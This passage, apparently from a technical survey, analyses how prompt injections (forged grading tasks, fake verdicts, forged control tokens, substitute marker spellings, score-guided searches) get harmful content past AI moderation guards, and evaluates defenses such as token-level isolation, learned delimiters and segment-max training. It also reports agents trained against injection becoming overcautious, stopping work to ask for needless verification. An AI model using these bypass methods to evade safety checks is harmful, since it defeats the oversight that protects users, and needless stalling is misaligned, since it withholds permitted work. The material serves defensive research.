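The word "robust" in the title of Na's paper means tolerant of mistakes in the training labels. When Na flipped up to 30% of the labels, the encoder's score fell only from 83.04 to 80.56. This result is useful to a team whose annotators make mistakes, but it doesn't test resistance to an attacker who controls the text of a post and not the training labels.

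An attack can still affect an encoder indirectly, through its training labels. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trained an encoder on the majority vote of seven safety judges. This is a cheap way to get labels, but if the training data contained injected text that fooled most of the judges, the encoder would learn to repeat their mistake.

### When the policy has to change

Changing LeanGuard's rules means retraining it, but Na found that a quarter of the training data, about 32,000 examples, was enough for a score of 81.43. A company with one stable policy could reasonably train the model once. Retraining would be impractical for a platform where each customer writes its own rules, or for a team that must respond to a new scam the same afternoon.

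Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured how well guards apply policies they were not trained on. They wrote policies for 20 content categories and kept both the categories and the policies out of the training data for AdaGuard, a guard that can answer with or without reasoning. The times are averages per input across all their tests.

| Guard | F1 on unseen policies | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.7 | 0.83 s |
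| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.64 s |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on every policy | 88.2 | 11.55 s |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on policies it predicts are hard | 88.2 | 7.45 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20b, low effort | 86.7 | 8.12 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20b, high effort | 77.7 | 62.97 s |

Reading the policy at run time seems to matter much more than reasoning about it. Reasoning added 1.6 points to AdaGuard's score, and gpt-oss-safeguard did worse at high reasoning effort than at low. The test probably favours AdaGuard, because the same process generated both its training data and the test's unseen policies. The figures measure accuracy, not resistance to injected text, and the table includes no encoder.

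Some encoders now accept a form of policy too. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes an encoder whose input includes task definitions, label names and label descriptions alongside the content. A developer can combine the supported tasks and labels at run time. The model is 23 to 90 times smaller than the generative guards it was compared with and came within 1.7 F1 points of the best of them at classifying prompts.

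This flexibility may bring back part of the weakness. GLiGuard processes the label text ℓ and the content c together, so its score has the form f(E(ℓ ‖ c)), where E is the encoder. Words in the content can therefore affect how the model represents the labels. Such an encoder meets the conditions of the inseparability theorem, which don't require a model to generate text. Testers should try forged label descriptions on it, just as they would try forged clauses on a policy-as-prompt guard.

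*GLiNER Guard* (2026) discusses an alternative called a bi-encoder, which encodes the labels separately from the content and stores the results. It scores label ℓ against content c as f(E₁(ℓ), E₂(c)), so an attacker who controls the content can change E₂(c) but not E₁(ℓ). The paper describes this design as attractive where policies differ between customers or change often, because adding a label doesn't require encoding the others again. However, a label with a description is much simpler than a policy full of exemptions and worked examples, so a developer should check that the labels and descriptions still express the policy's rules.

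### The missing comparison

A controlled test of the original claim would separately vary whether a guard reads the policy and whether it generates text. A researcher would train four guards from one base model on the same content. Two would read the policy in their input, and two would learn it only from labels. Within each pair, one guard would write its verdict and the other would return a label score.

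The two guards that read a policy would need training examples whose correct label changes with the policy, or they could learn to ignore the policy. The other two guards would learn the labels for just one of those policies, and the attack test would use that same policy for all four guards.

The researcher would then take the items that all four guards flag and add neutral filler, an instruction, a forged verdict or a complete forged task in the guard's own format. They would subtract the bypass rate for filler from the rate for each attack. If reading a policy causes the weakness, both policy-reading guards should do worse, whatever form their output takes. If generating text causes it, both guards that write their verdicts should do worse. The researcher would also test harmless items with the same additions to see whether a guard resists attacks by flagging anything unusual.

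We found no published experiment of this kind. Na's models would be an easier place to start, because the encoder and the generative guards were trained on the same examples. Comparing them would test both kinds of guard against the same attacks on the same task, though it couldn't separate the effect of the design from that of the pretraining.

| Design | Who it suits | What it gives up | Test still needed |
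|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with fixed labels, such as LeanGuard | A service with one stable policy, heavy traffic and little time per item | Quick rule changes, written reasons and coverage of harms outside its labels | The same injected text on an encoder and a generative guard trained on the same data |
| Encoder that reads label descriptions, such as GLiGuard | A team whose changing rules fit into short labels | Some of the protection that comes from keeping the policy out of the input | Forged label descriptions, with joint and separate encoding |
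| Generative guard with a run-time policy, such as Shieldstral | A platform with detailed rules that change often or differ between customers | Protection from forged tasks and clauses | The same base model with the policy in its input and with the policy only in its training labels |
| Reasoning guard with a run-time policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard | A team that also needs written reasons and can wait for them | Speed, in addition to the protection that Shieldstral lacks | The same weights under attack with reasoning on and off |

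## Separating policy from content in the input format

A developer who needs a guard that reads its policy at run time can still change how the application assembles the input. The simplest changes add a sentence to the policy or edit the content before inserting it. Deeper changes limit which tokens the content can produce, or give policy and content different vectors inside the model. The simple changes did very little when tested on a guard. Some of the deeper ones look much better, but most of the evidence for them comes from assistants and agents.

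### Directives, escaping and fences

Kanwat tested four prompt-level defenses on Shieldstral against the attack that combines a forged question with a harmless decoy. Without these defenses, the attack had got all 75 flagged requests past the guard.

| Measure | What it changes | What it assumes | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The policy tells the guard to ignore instructions in the content | The attack contains an instruction | Unchanged |
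| Escaping | The application replaces the brackets in the content | The guard needs those exact characters to recognise a label | 88% |
| Stripping | The application deletes labels from the content | The filter recognises every label that the guard would | 91% |
| Fencing | A random marker surrounds the content | The guard treats everything inside the marker as one text | 93% |

The last three rates match 66, 68 and 70 of 75 requests, so the order among them means little.

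A guard could follow the directive perfectly and still clear a scam, because it can grade the wrong text (target rebinding) without obeying any injected order. A better directive would define everything in the content slot, including any questions and labels, as one text. That would address this mistake, but the guard would still have to find the end of the slot using plain-text labels that the attacker can copy.

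A warning in the system message to treat the user's text as data helps some models resist injected orders. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested five assistants on sentiment classification, textual entailment (whether one statement follows from another) and question answering, using an injected order to print a particular string. Adding the warning reduced the order's success rate from 58% to zero on Gemma-4-31B and from 64% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B. On gpt-oss-20b, the parent of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, the order worked 98% of the time without the warning and 99% with it. The safeguard model resists orders much better than that, but developers should still test such a warning on their own guard before relying on it.

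Escaping probably failed because Shieldstral accepts labels in many styles, so changing the brackets produces another style it accepts. The stripping result is harder to explain, since the same words without any labels had not led the guard to clear anything. Perhaps the filter removed only the labels it was built to match and left enough structure for the guard to recognise a task.

Filters also damage legitimate content. Yang and colleagues asked their five assistants to copy, inspect or redact blocks of text that contained the models' own control markers. The models got 2.2% of answers right when the markers were deleted first, 24.1% when they were replaced with similar-looking characters, and 59.9% when the text stayed intact but its markers became ordinary tokens. The researchers built these blocks to contain markers, so the figures don't show how often a filter would damage normal posts.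 They matter most for a guard that reads code, agent logs or discussions of prompt injection. With filtering, the guard may also judge a cleaned copy while the system behind it receives the original.

A random fence keeps an attacker from closing it early, because the attacker can't guess the marker. But target rebinding doesn't require closing the fence, since a forged task inside it can still look like the latest task in the input. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes some related defenses that may have the same problem. One of them, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, varies the separators and the prompt's layout so that an attacker can't predict them. This could make it harder to forge an exact format, but an attack on Shieldstral doesn't need the exact format.

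*INFUSE* includes a similar measure for agents. It wraps everything the agent observes in typed delimiters that name the source, without changing the user's request or the observed text. A guard would still need to learn to use these source labels to determine which text it should grade.

### Role boundaries

Putting the policy in the system message and the content in the user message separates them reliably only if the content cannot produce the real markers between messages and the model uses those markers to tell policy from content.

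The second assumption probably failed on gpt-oss-safeguard, where forging the message format got 71.7% of flagged items cleared despite the role boundary. One possible explanation is the role confusion that *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found in chat models.

The first assumption is hard to check from outside. Kanwat describes the forged markers as plain text, but reached this guard through a paid API, where a tester can't see the token numbers the model receives. If the service converted typed markers into real ones, the attack crossed the boundary using real markers, which is a more ordinary method.

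GuardRebind placed the content only in the user message and didn't test the same guard with the policy and content in one message, so its result also doesn't show that the boundary is useless. A tester could run both layouts on gpt-oss-safeguard and compare bypass rates on the items that the guard flags in both. Until then, keeping the policy and content in separate messages is a sensible default because it takes almost no extra work.

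### Keeping typed text from becoming a control token

A control token marks a turn, a role, a tool result or a similar part of the input. Many tokenizers first search the text for strings on a list of added tokens and replace each match with a reserved number. They then split the remaining text into ordinary word pieces. If an application joins the template and the content into one string before tokenization, the tokenizer treats a marker typed by a scammer the same way as one added by the application.

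Yang and colleagues audited 256 tokenizers from widely downloaded chat models and found that every one converted at least one typed marker into a control token. Developers usually respond by switching on an option that encodes special tokens as ordinary text (split_special_tokens in Hugging Face's software). With the option on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still had at least one marker that an attacker could forge.

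The option misses these markers because it covers only tokens that the model's configuration declares special, and many configurations don't declare the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Forgeable reasoning markers are a particular concern for reasoning guards, because an attacker could put a fake rationale between real reasoning markers instead of just imitating the guard's style.

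The problem varies by model family. With the option on, 85% of the Qwen tokenizers in the audit were still forgeable, but none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI were. The audit covered chat models, but a guard tuned from one will often keep its tokenizer. On Shieldstral, Kanwat checked that content couldn't produce any of the tokens the option misses.

A safer approach tokenizes the content on its own:

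1. The application fills in the guard's template with the content slot empty, then tokenizes the trusted text before and after the slot.
2. It tokenizes the content with a copy of the tokenizer that has no list of added tokens. A typed marker now has nothing to match, so it becomes ordinary word pieces.
3. It places one boundary token before the content and another after it. These are reserved tokens that mark the edges of the slot and that no input text can produce.
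4. It joins the lists of token numbers and sends them directly to the model. Turning the list back into text and tokenizing it again would recreate the forged control tokens.

Let C be the set of control tokens and E(t) the tokens that the content encoder produces from text t. The second step guarantees that E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t, if all control tokens come from the removed list. Yang and colleagues also tried more than 16,000 altered spellings of control markers. With the usual option on, 5.1% of the spellings still produced a control token, but none did with their version of the second step.

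Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that bypassing the list by calling the inner word-piece model directly also skips the steps that prepare the text. This loses leading spaces and some accents, and returns nothing for emoji. A test using only plain English markers would miss the bug. In a guard, it would hide part of the content from review, including any threat or insult expressed in emoji.

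They also found that five of Kimi-K2's tool markers are in its base vocabulary, so emptying the list isn't enough. For such models, they use an encoder that can't produce a reserved number and encodes the same text with other numbers instead.

### Why boundary tokens did nothing by themselves

Kanwat tested boundary tokens on Shieldstral without training the guard to use them. Forged tasks cleared 75.0% of attacked inputs in the original format and 76.8% with the boundary tokens. Accuracy on clean content also hardly changed.

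No attack produced either boundary token, and the forged task stayed inside the content slot in every case. But the two tokens had never appeared in pretraining, so the model had not learned to treat them as the edges of a single document. It still relied on the plain-text labels it had learned, including those in the attacker's text. Kanwat had predicted this, expecting the bypass rate to stay at 50% or more without training.

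This result separates two goals of secure delimiters that people often combine. A tokenizer can guarantee that an attacker never produces a certain token, but only training can make that token affect the verdict, so training with boundary tokens is a separate defense from the tokenizer's guarantee.

### What a forged control token is worth

Closing the control-token channel matters only if real control tokens help the attacker. Zhan and colleagues measured this by keeping the attack's text fixed and changing only its token IDs. They tested agents on InjecAgent, a benchmark where a tool's output contains a malicious instruction, and counted an attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool.

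Encoding a marker as ordinary text also makes the input 7 to 33 tokens longer. To separate this from the loss of the control tokens, they created a comparison version that kept the real tokens but split some ordinary words into extra pieces. The value of the control tokens is then

Δ = A(real tokens, extra pieces) − A(ordinary tokens),

where A is the attack success rate and both versions contain the same text and the same number of tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, Δ was between 39 and 66 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B it was 8 points for attacks that called a harmful tool and close to zero for attacks that stole data.

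Yang and colleagues seem to disagree. In their main test on assistants, a fake user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with real control tokens and 92.8% without them, a difference of only 7 points. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which both teams tested, help reconcile the two findings. The fake turn worked almost every time in either form when the system message had no warning. With the warning, it worked 98.3% of the time with real tokens but only 50.0% with ordinary ones.

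A real control token may help most when something else already makes the model resist injected instructions. That is a good reason to combine a warning with proper token handling, even where neither does much alone. The same may be true for guards that already resist such instructions, but neither team tested a guard.

The guard results are less promising. Kanwat found that using real control-token syntax instead of ordinary labels in forged tasks changed the bypass rate by between −1.5 and +10.4 points, with a clear increase only on Shieldstral. A defense against forged control tokens therefore can't prevent many of these bypasses, because the attack works nearly as well with plain text.

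Removing the control tokens can help an attacker. In the main test by Yang and colleagues, a forged system message succeeded 46.9% of the time when its markers were real control tokens and 68.0% when they were turned into ordinary text. They suggest that ordinary text keeps the whole forgery inside the current user turn, where the models are more likely to act on it. Developers should therefore rerun the attacks after changing the tokenizer, because some success rates may rise.

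### Attackers can look for substitutes

Zhan and colleagues also let an attacker respond to the defense. The defense encoded all the real markers as ordinary text, and the attacker looked for other spellings that would work as well. They chose the best spelling on one set of cases and tested it on another.

| Model | No defense | Best of six preset spellings | Best spelling from a search |
|---|---|---|---|
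| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

On three of the models, the best spelling used ordinary tokens whose starting vectors were close to those of the real markers. A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B helps explain why. The researchers replaced only the vector at each marker with that of the nearest ordinary token, and the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the original vector. The tokenizer had blocked the reserved number, but the model responded in much the same way to a similar vector.

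Attacks using ordinary tokens also bypassed the defense on Qwen3-8B. They succeeded 75.3% of the time when the model reasoned before acting, as it normally does, but only 35.8% of the time with reasoning switched off. Attacks with real control tokens became slightly more successful without reasoning. Reasoning apparently helped the model recognise a fake turn from its wording and then act on it. A reasoning guard might likewise benefit less from blocked control tokens than a guard that answers immediately. This is worth testing on a model that can do both.

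### Delimiters with learned vectors

*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds four delimiter tokens to mark the start and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data. Training gives these tokens their meaning by changing only their vectors.

For each training example, y⁺ is the original model's reply to the clean input and y⁻ is its reply under attack. The vectors are adjusted to minimise

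L = −log p(y⁺) − λ log σ(β[log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)]),

where p is the probability that the model with delimiters gives to a reply, σ is the logistic function, and λ and β set the strength of the second term. The first term rewards the reply that the model would have given without an attack. The second makes that reply more likely relative to the one the attacker caused, and applies only to attacked examples.

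The method greatly reduced successful injections in four assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions with injected orders, the strongest of three attacks had succeeded 55–94% of the time. With the learned delimiters, none of the attacks succeeded. On SEP, where the injected instruction varies with the example, the success rate fell from 74–87% to about 2%.

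The position of the learned tokens mattered as well as their training. When Zhao and colleagues put all four tokens at the start of the input on Llama-3.1-8B, attacks on SEP succeeded 33.8% of the time. Placing them at the edges of the instruction and data reduced the success rate to 3.4%, even without the second term of the training objective. This makes it less likely that the tokens simply act as a general warning.

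The test against attackers who know the defense is much weaker. It used five patterns of forged delimiters, all of which had also appeared in training. Attack success rates never exceeded 0.48%, which shows resistance to familiar forgeries but not to an attacker who searches for new ones. The test also measured only whether a model followed an injected instruction. None of the attacks tested whether a guard would grade a harmless decoy, so the result provides little evidence about target rebinding.

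The same training objective could work on a guard, with the correct verdict as y⁺ and the verdict under attack as y⁻. The rest of the model stays frozen, so a developer could restore the original guard exactly by removing the delimiters. It is unclear whether four vectors are enough to change which text a guard grades.

### Different vectors for every content token

Delimiters mark only the edges of the content, so the model has to keep track of which side each token is on. *ASIDE* describes a method that marks every content token instead. The application tells the model which tokens are data. The model takes each data token's usual starting vector, splits it into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees:

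(a, b) → (−b, a).

Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors, and attackers can't change which kind of vector a token gets through what they write, as long as the application labels every part of the input correctly. The method adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn to use the rotated vectors.

The baseline was a normal model with the same fine-tuning, special delimiters and a prompt explaining which text was data. None of the models saw attacks in training. The rotation lowered average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of injections in text, but only from 45% to 36% on another. It had no overall effect on RuLES, which tests whether a user can make the model break a rule it was given.

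A further experiment gives good evidence that the rotation itself causes the improvement. When the researchers gave the injected text ordinary instruction vectors, the model followed it almost twice as often. ISE, an alternative method that adds a learned offset to data vectors instead of rotating them, barely improved on the normal model in most tests.

Yang and colleagues independently tested published versions of these models. The rotated model almost never followed their injections, including fake turns and fake system messages. But it answered only 74.7% of clean questions correctly, compared with 86.1% for the matching normal model. The ASIDE paper had reported little or no loss on other tests of usefulness. For a guard, an 11-point loss could cancel much of the benefit, since each extra mistake on clean content may let a harmful post through or block a harmless one.

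These tests all used assistants. The design should suit a guard, because the application already knows which text is policy and which is content. It might also weaken forged grading tasks, since a forged question would no longer start with the same vectors as the developer's. But the model's later layers still mix the two kinds of text, so different starting vectors don't guarantee the right verdict. A developer would have to fine-tune the guard on moderation examples and label the sample posts inside the policy as policy.

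### Typed input fields

An interface can accept the policy, question and content as separate fields, as Jev does. An attacker then can't use the content field to overwrite the question field or add another question to the request. Kanwat points out that none of the forgeries Li and colleagues tried on Jev introduced a new task. Those tests therefore don't show whether separate fields stop target rebinding.

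Forged approvals and verdicts show a limit of the method. They got 19 to 29% of flagged phishing emails past Jev without changing its question, because the attacker could put the false verdict in the record that Jev had to judge. A typed field controls where a value appears, but not whether the value is true or how much weight the model gives it.

A developer can stop outsiders from adding fields to the record by defining a fixed set of fields and rejecting any others. The application should add the real moderation result in a field that outsiders can't write to. An email's own claim to have passed moderation would then stay in the body field. The claim could still mislead the guard, but it would look less like an official result.

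Field types can also be lost when separate fields are merged into one piece of text before reaching the model, as in Shieldstral's single user message. A developer needs to check what happens to the fields after the interface accepts them.

### Reviewing a guard's input format

A developer can use these checks before releasing a guard and after any change to its template, tokenizer or serving software:

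1. **Inspect the token numbers.** Record the exact tokens that the model receives and mark which came from the developer, the model's maker and an outsider. Two inputs can look identical as text and contain different control tokens.
2. **Find the policy.** Put it in a separate message if the guard supports this. New guards don't always do so: the template for DARWIN-Guard, in *DARWIN* (2026), places the task instructions, policy and content together in one user message.
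3. **Try every control marker in the content.** Include the markers for tools and reasoning, with changes in case, spacing and character form. None should produce a reserved token.
4. **Check ordinary content.** Run posts with emoji, accents, code and leading spaces through the encoder, then decode them. The text should match the original exactly.
5. **Compare the two copies.** Make sure that the guard judges the same content that the application will publish or pass to another model. If a filter changes one copy, it should change the other too.
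6. **List who can write each field.** Reject unexpected fields, and keep outsiders' claims about approval out of fields reserved for real results.
7. **Check what the guard has to grade.** If the template asks only about the last user turn, confirm that a fake turn inside the content can't become the target.
8. **Attack the finished format.** Use a complete forged task in the guard's own style, along with neutral filler of the same length. Run both on the old and new formats, and compare the results on items that both versions flag.

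## Training the guard to keep policy and content apart

A reserved token can mark the edge of the content, but a model has to learn what the token means. Adding boundary tokens alone left Shieldstral as easy to fool as before, because its training had not linked them to its verdicts. Researchers first taught this kind of separation to assistants, which should ignore injected text. A guard has to judge injected text along with the rest of the content, so training it to ignore that text gives attackers a new way to evade it.

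### How the training began

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) proposed giving a model its instruction and data as separate inputs, much as databases receive commands and data separately to prevent SQL injection. Ordinary software joins the two with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. They then fine-tuned the model on examples of three kinds. About half are ordinary tasks, a quarter have a second instruction added to the data, and a quarter have a fake answer followed by a second instruction. The correct output is always the answer to the real instruction.

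The added instructions come from the same collection as the real ones, so the model can't recognise them by subject or tone and has to rely on their location. An earlier defense trained its model on specially written attacks, but a standard override phrase still worked against it 54% of the time on StruQ's test set.

In one test, an attack that faked the end of one task and the start of another succeeded 96% of the time on an undefended Llama 7B model. Plain delimiters around the data reduced the success rate to 85%, a written warning before the data reduced it to 83%, and StruQ reduced it to zero.

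The filter and the training defend against different attacks. In a separate test without the filter, the trained model resisted every hand-written attack, but Chen and colleagues say exact copies of the real delimiters would still have worked. Neither defence reliably stopped attacks optimised with the model's gradients, which succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blamed the training objective. StruQ minimises −log p(y⁺ | x), where x is the attacked input and y⁺ is the answer to the real instruction. The model learns what to write, but never sees y⁻, the answer the attacker wants. SecAlign trains on both answers with a method called direct preference optimization:

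L = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))]).

Here p₀ is the model before this training, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Across five models, hand-written attacks never succeeded, and optimised attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time in most cases.

That improvement may matter less for a guard. The SecAlign paper points out that a classifier has so few possible outputs that encouraging the right one is nearly the same as discouraging the wrong one. If a guard answers only yes or no, raising the probability of one answer lowers that of the other. But a reasoning guard writes many tokens before its verdict, so it is closer to an assistant in this respect.

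### Stronger attacks and newer defenses

The low success rates didn't hold against stronger attacks. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign resisted almost all injections optimised with a standard gradient method, but that attacks designed around the models' architecture broke fine-tuned defenses.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, tested Meta-SecAlign, a 2025 successor to SecAlign, on the assistant Qwen3.6-27B. They trained a separate attacker model against each defended version and gave each attacker ten tries per example.

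| Defense | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with one reward per answer | 15.0% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% |

SecOPD gives feedback on each token instead of on the whole answer. The model being trained writes an answer to the attacked input. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same input without the injection and scores every token z_t of that answer:

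A_t = log p₀(z_t | clean input, z_<t) − log p(z_t | attacked input, z_<t),

where z_<t is the part of the answer already written. A token that makes sense only as a reply to the injection gets a negative value, and training makes it less likely. This helps when an answer completes the real task and then also obeys the attacker, because the useful part needn't be penalised.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, apply a similar idea to agents. They train the model to behave on both clean and attacked inputs as the original model does on the clean input. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, this cut the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of clean tasks it completed fell from 84.5% to 83.5%. SecAlign++, a version of Meta-SecAlign, resisted attacks equally well but completed only 77.3% of clean tasks.

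Some models trained with the older methods became too suspicious of tool outputs. In one example, an agent with permission to change a password stopped and asked the user for a verification code that it could have retrieved itself. RAISED avoided such failures in the examples its developers give. However, they tested it only on attacks fixed in advance, so its 1.0% result doesn't measure how well it would resist a trained attacker.

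SecOPD trains the model to reason as if the injection were absent, and Peng and colleagues warn that this could hamper detectors that read the reasoning. If SecOPD were adapted to a reasoning guard, the guard might reach the right verdict but leave no sign in its log that somebody had tried to manipulate it.

### Why a guard needs a different target

All these methods protect assistants, which can sensibly be trained to respond as they would to the clean input because answering the injection was never part of their job. A guard, however, must judge everything in the content slot, including the injection. If a harmless post is followed by a forged task that contains a threat, a guard trained to respond as it would to the clean post learns to overlook the threat.

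Kanwat's method, segment-max self-distillation, trains the guard to score the whole content at least as high as its most harmful part. A frozen copy of the original guard supplies the scores. If f₀ is that copy's score, c is the whole content and S(c) is the set of its segments, the target is

t(c) = max(f₀(c), max_{s ∈ S(c)} f₀(s)).

In an attacked training example, the segments are the original item and the decoy. A clean example has no separate segments, so its target is the original guard's own score. Kanwat compared this approach with a clean-copy target, which uses only the original item's score and so resembles the assistant methods. The invented scores below show the difference.

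| Score | Harmful request, then benign decoy | Benign text, then harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Original item alone | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Added text alone | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Whole content, original guard | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| **Segment-max target** | **0.98** | **0.97** |
| **Clean-copy target** | **0.98** | **0.02** |

Both targets correct the guard's mistake on the harmful request. For the benign text followed by harm, the original guard was already right, and the clean-copy target would train it to be wrong.

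Training then moves the guard's score p towards the target t by minimising the cross-entropy,

L = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)].

In the first case, the loss is about 3.44 when the guard scores the content at 0.03, and falls to about 0.10 when the guard scores it at 0.98. The guard always reads the whole content. The segment boundaries are needed only to compute the training targets, and they are known because Kanwat generated the attacks. Nobody has to label the injected segment, because the maximum is computed the same way whichever one it is.

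Kanwat's experiment confirmed the problem with the clean-copy target. When harmful text followed benign text inside a forged task, the original Shieldstral and the version with segment-max training both flagged 100% of the examples, while the clean-copy version flagged 0.8%. The segment-max versions still flagged 95.5 to 98.7% when the harmful texts had not appeared in training.

The target also includes the score for the whole content, in case two parts are harmful only together. This helps only if the original guard recognises the combination, and Kanwat did not test any attack that splits harm this way.

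Scoring content by its worst part could also conflict with some policies. For example, a policy may allow a user to quote a scam message to warn others, even though the most harmful segment of the post is a scam. Kanwat's clean examples keep the guard's score for the whole text, which should limit this conflict. Still, a developer whose policy permits quotation should test quoted material under its own label, because it closely resembles the attacked examples.

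### Results on Shieldstral

The training set contained 5,000 items. Each appeared once in its clean form and twice with added text, usually a forged task. Another 1,250 examples were harmless texts with label-like structure, such as forms and chat logs, so that the guard wouldn't learn to flag structure itself. One training run took about 17 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

The bypass rates in the table come from types of forgery, decoys and forged questions that Kanwat kept out of training. AUROC measures how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. The last two columns show how often each version flagged harmless text with a forged task attached.

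| Version | Bypass rate | AUROC | Flagged with a benign decoy | Flagged with a harmful decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 0.81 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Segment-max | 0.8–1.6% | 0.80 | 0.7% | 100% |
| Segment-max with boundary tokens | 0.9% | 0.80 | 0.8% | 100% |
| Clean-copy target | 2.1% | 0.82 | 0.7% | 0.8% |

The clean-copy version's flaw appears only in the last column, so a tester who measured just bypasses and ordinary accuracy would have missed it.

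Boundary tokens made almost no difference to these results once the guard had been trained. StruQ reports a similar result for assistants. With its training and filter in place, the strongest delimiter attack succeeded about 1% of the time with either plain-text or reserved delimiters.

The loss of accuracy is small but uncertain. Before the test, Kanwat set 0.01 as the largest acceptable drop in AUROC. The version with boundary tokens lost 0.010, with an interval from a loss of 0.041 to a gain of 0.021, so the test can't rule out a loss four times the limit.

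Training also didn't help the guard catch harm it had missed. On a clean sample, it caught about 47% of harmful items both before and after training. By the earlier formula for the share passed, forged tasks would get roughly 88% of harmful items past the original guard (0.53 + 0.47 × 0.75) and 54% past the trained one, though nearly all of the 54% would have passed without an attack.

Ordinary adversarial training, which used the true labels instead of the original guard's scores, caught more. It raised detection to 83–85%, but also raised false alarms on harmless items from 5.9% to 12.6–14.9%. In a test with fixed decoys, attacks got about 1% of flagged items past the resulting guard, compared with 1.2–2.0% after segment-max training. But the guard flagged only 8.0–8.6% of the harmless texts followed by harmful ones. Kanwat prefers segment-max training because it preserves the original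 guard's judgement on clean content. That is a good reason if the developer is happy with the original guard, but a weaker one if that guard misses half of the harm. Training on true labels for every segment might combine the advantages of both methods, but Kanwat didn't test this.

### Costs on other guards

The same training reduced the bypass rate on Llama Guard 3 1B from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the guard then flagged harmless text carrying a harmless forged task 22.5% of the time, up from 2.4%. On Qwen3Guard, this false-positive rate rose from 10.5% to 25.9%, and the training had little benefit because most of the forgeries in this test already failed against that guard. Kanwat doesn't know why the false-positive rate rose so much more than on Shieldstral.

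The extra false alarms seem confined to text that imitates a grading task. Llama Guard 3 flagged 23.4% of ordinary structured texts before training and 23.0% after, although most of those test texts had also been in its training data. A shop's product reviews would rarely trigger these false alarms, but posts on a forum about guard models might do so every day. An attacker could also trigger them deliberately to fill a review queue with harmless posts.

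None of the three guards that Kanwat trained writes out its reasoning. Segment-max training also needs a score, but gpt-oss-safeguard returns only a verdict. A developer could estimate a score by running the original guard several times on each segment and counting the verdicts, or could instead adapt SecOPD's token-level feedback so that the frozen copy reads the most harmful segment rather than the clean input. Either method would need testing, because these results don't show how training would change a guard's reasoning.

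### Attacks on the trained guard

The bypass rate of about 1% applies to attacks prepared in advance. The score-guided search described earlier still got 47 of 50 flagged items past the trained guard, and 34 past a guard with both training and boundary tokens. This was the only test in which the tokens clearly helped. It used one trained model of each kind, so some of the gap could come from differences between training runs.

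Harmless text alone also worked on 26 of the 47 items, and training against forged tasks can't be expected to remove this weakness. Training did reduce it, most clearly for an attacker without feedback. The first harmless text tried on each item worked on 6% of items against the trained guard, down from 28% against the original.

An attacker needs the guard's score, so hiding it from users helps only if the attacker can't run the guard privately. Kanwat has published a trained version of Shieldstral, and anyone can use it to search for attacks offline. A developer who deploys that version unchanged should assume that attackers have its scores.

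### Learning the wrong cue

A model can learn to resist the attacks in its training data by picking up on an accidental feature they share. Li, Yu and colleagues tested for this using only harmless prompts in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026). They put two unrelated exam questions in each prompt and counted how often a model refused each one. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused 6% of the questions in first place and 90% of those in second place. Without that training, the model refused 0.5% and 4%. A Mistral model trained with SecAlign went from 1.1% to 89.6%.

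StruQ's training data makes this shortcut easy to learn. The injected instruction always comes at the end of the data, so "ignore a second task that comes later" works as well in training as "ignore instructions in the data".

Kanwat's training set has a similar imbalance. About 95% of the attacked examples put the forged task in the same position, and most of the successful searches against the trained guard put it in a different position. This is consistent with the guard having learned partly from position. But the searches also used a different kind of decoy, and Kanwat's test doesn't separate the effects of position and decoy type.

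Detectors can also treat certain words as signs of an attack. Li, Yu and colleagues tested five commercial and open detectors on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. Lakera Guard rejected 58.5% of them, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The paper attributes increases of this size to the trigger words, but its follow-up test suggests a smaller effect. With those words removed, Lakera Guard still rejected 47.7% of the same prompts, so most of the difference came from something else about them. ProtectAI's detector had the largest drop, from 53.9% to 23.8%.

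A low bypass rate can therefore come from a guard that understands its task or from one that reacts to position and vocabulary. A developer who claims that training has made a guard robust should report:

- The bypass rate on attacks that differ from the training attacks in position, label style, language and decoy, with a list of whatever didn't vary.
- The bypass rate against someone who adapts to the finished guard, including what the attacker could see, how many tries were allowed, and how well harmless text did with the same number of tries.
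- Detection and false alarms on ordinary content before and after training, with intervals for the differences.
- The flag rate on harmless content that looks like an attack, such as quoted instructions, forms and discussions of prompt injection.
- The flag rate on harmful text placed after harmless text, since this was the failure that the clean-copy version's other scores hid.
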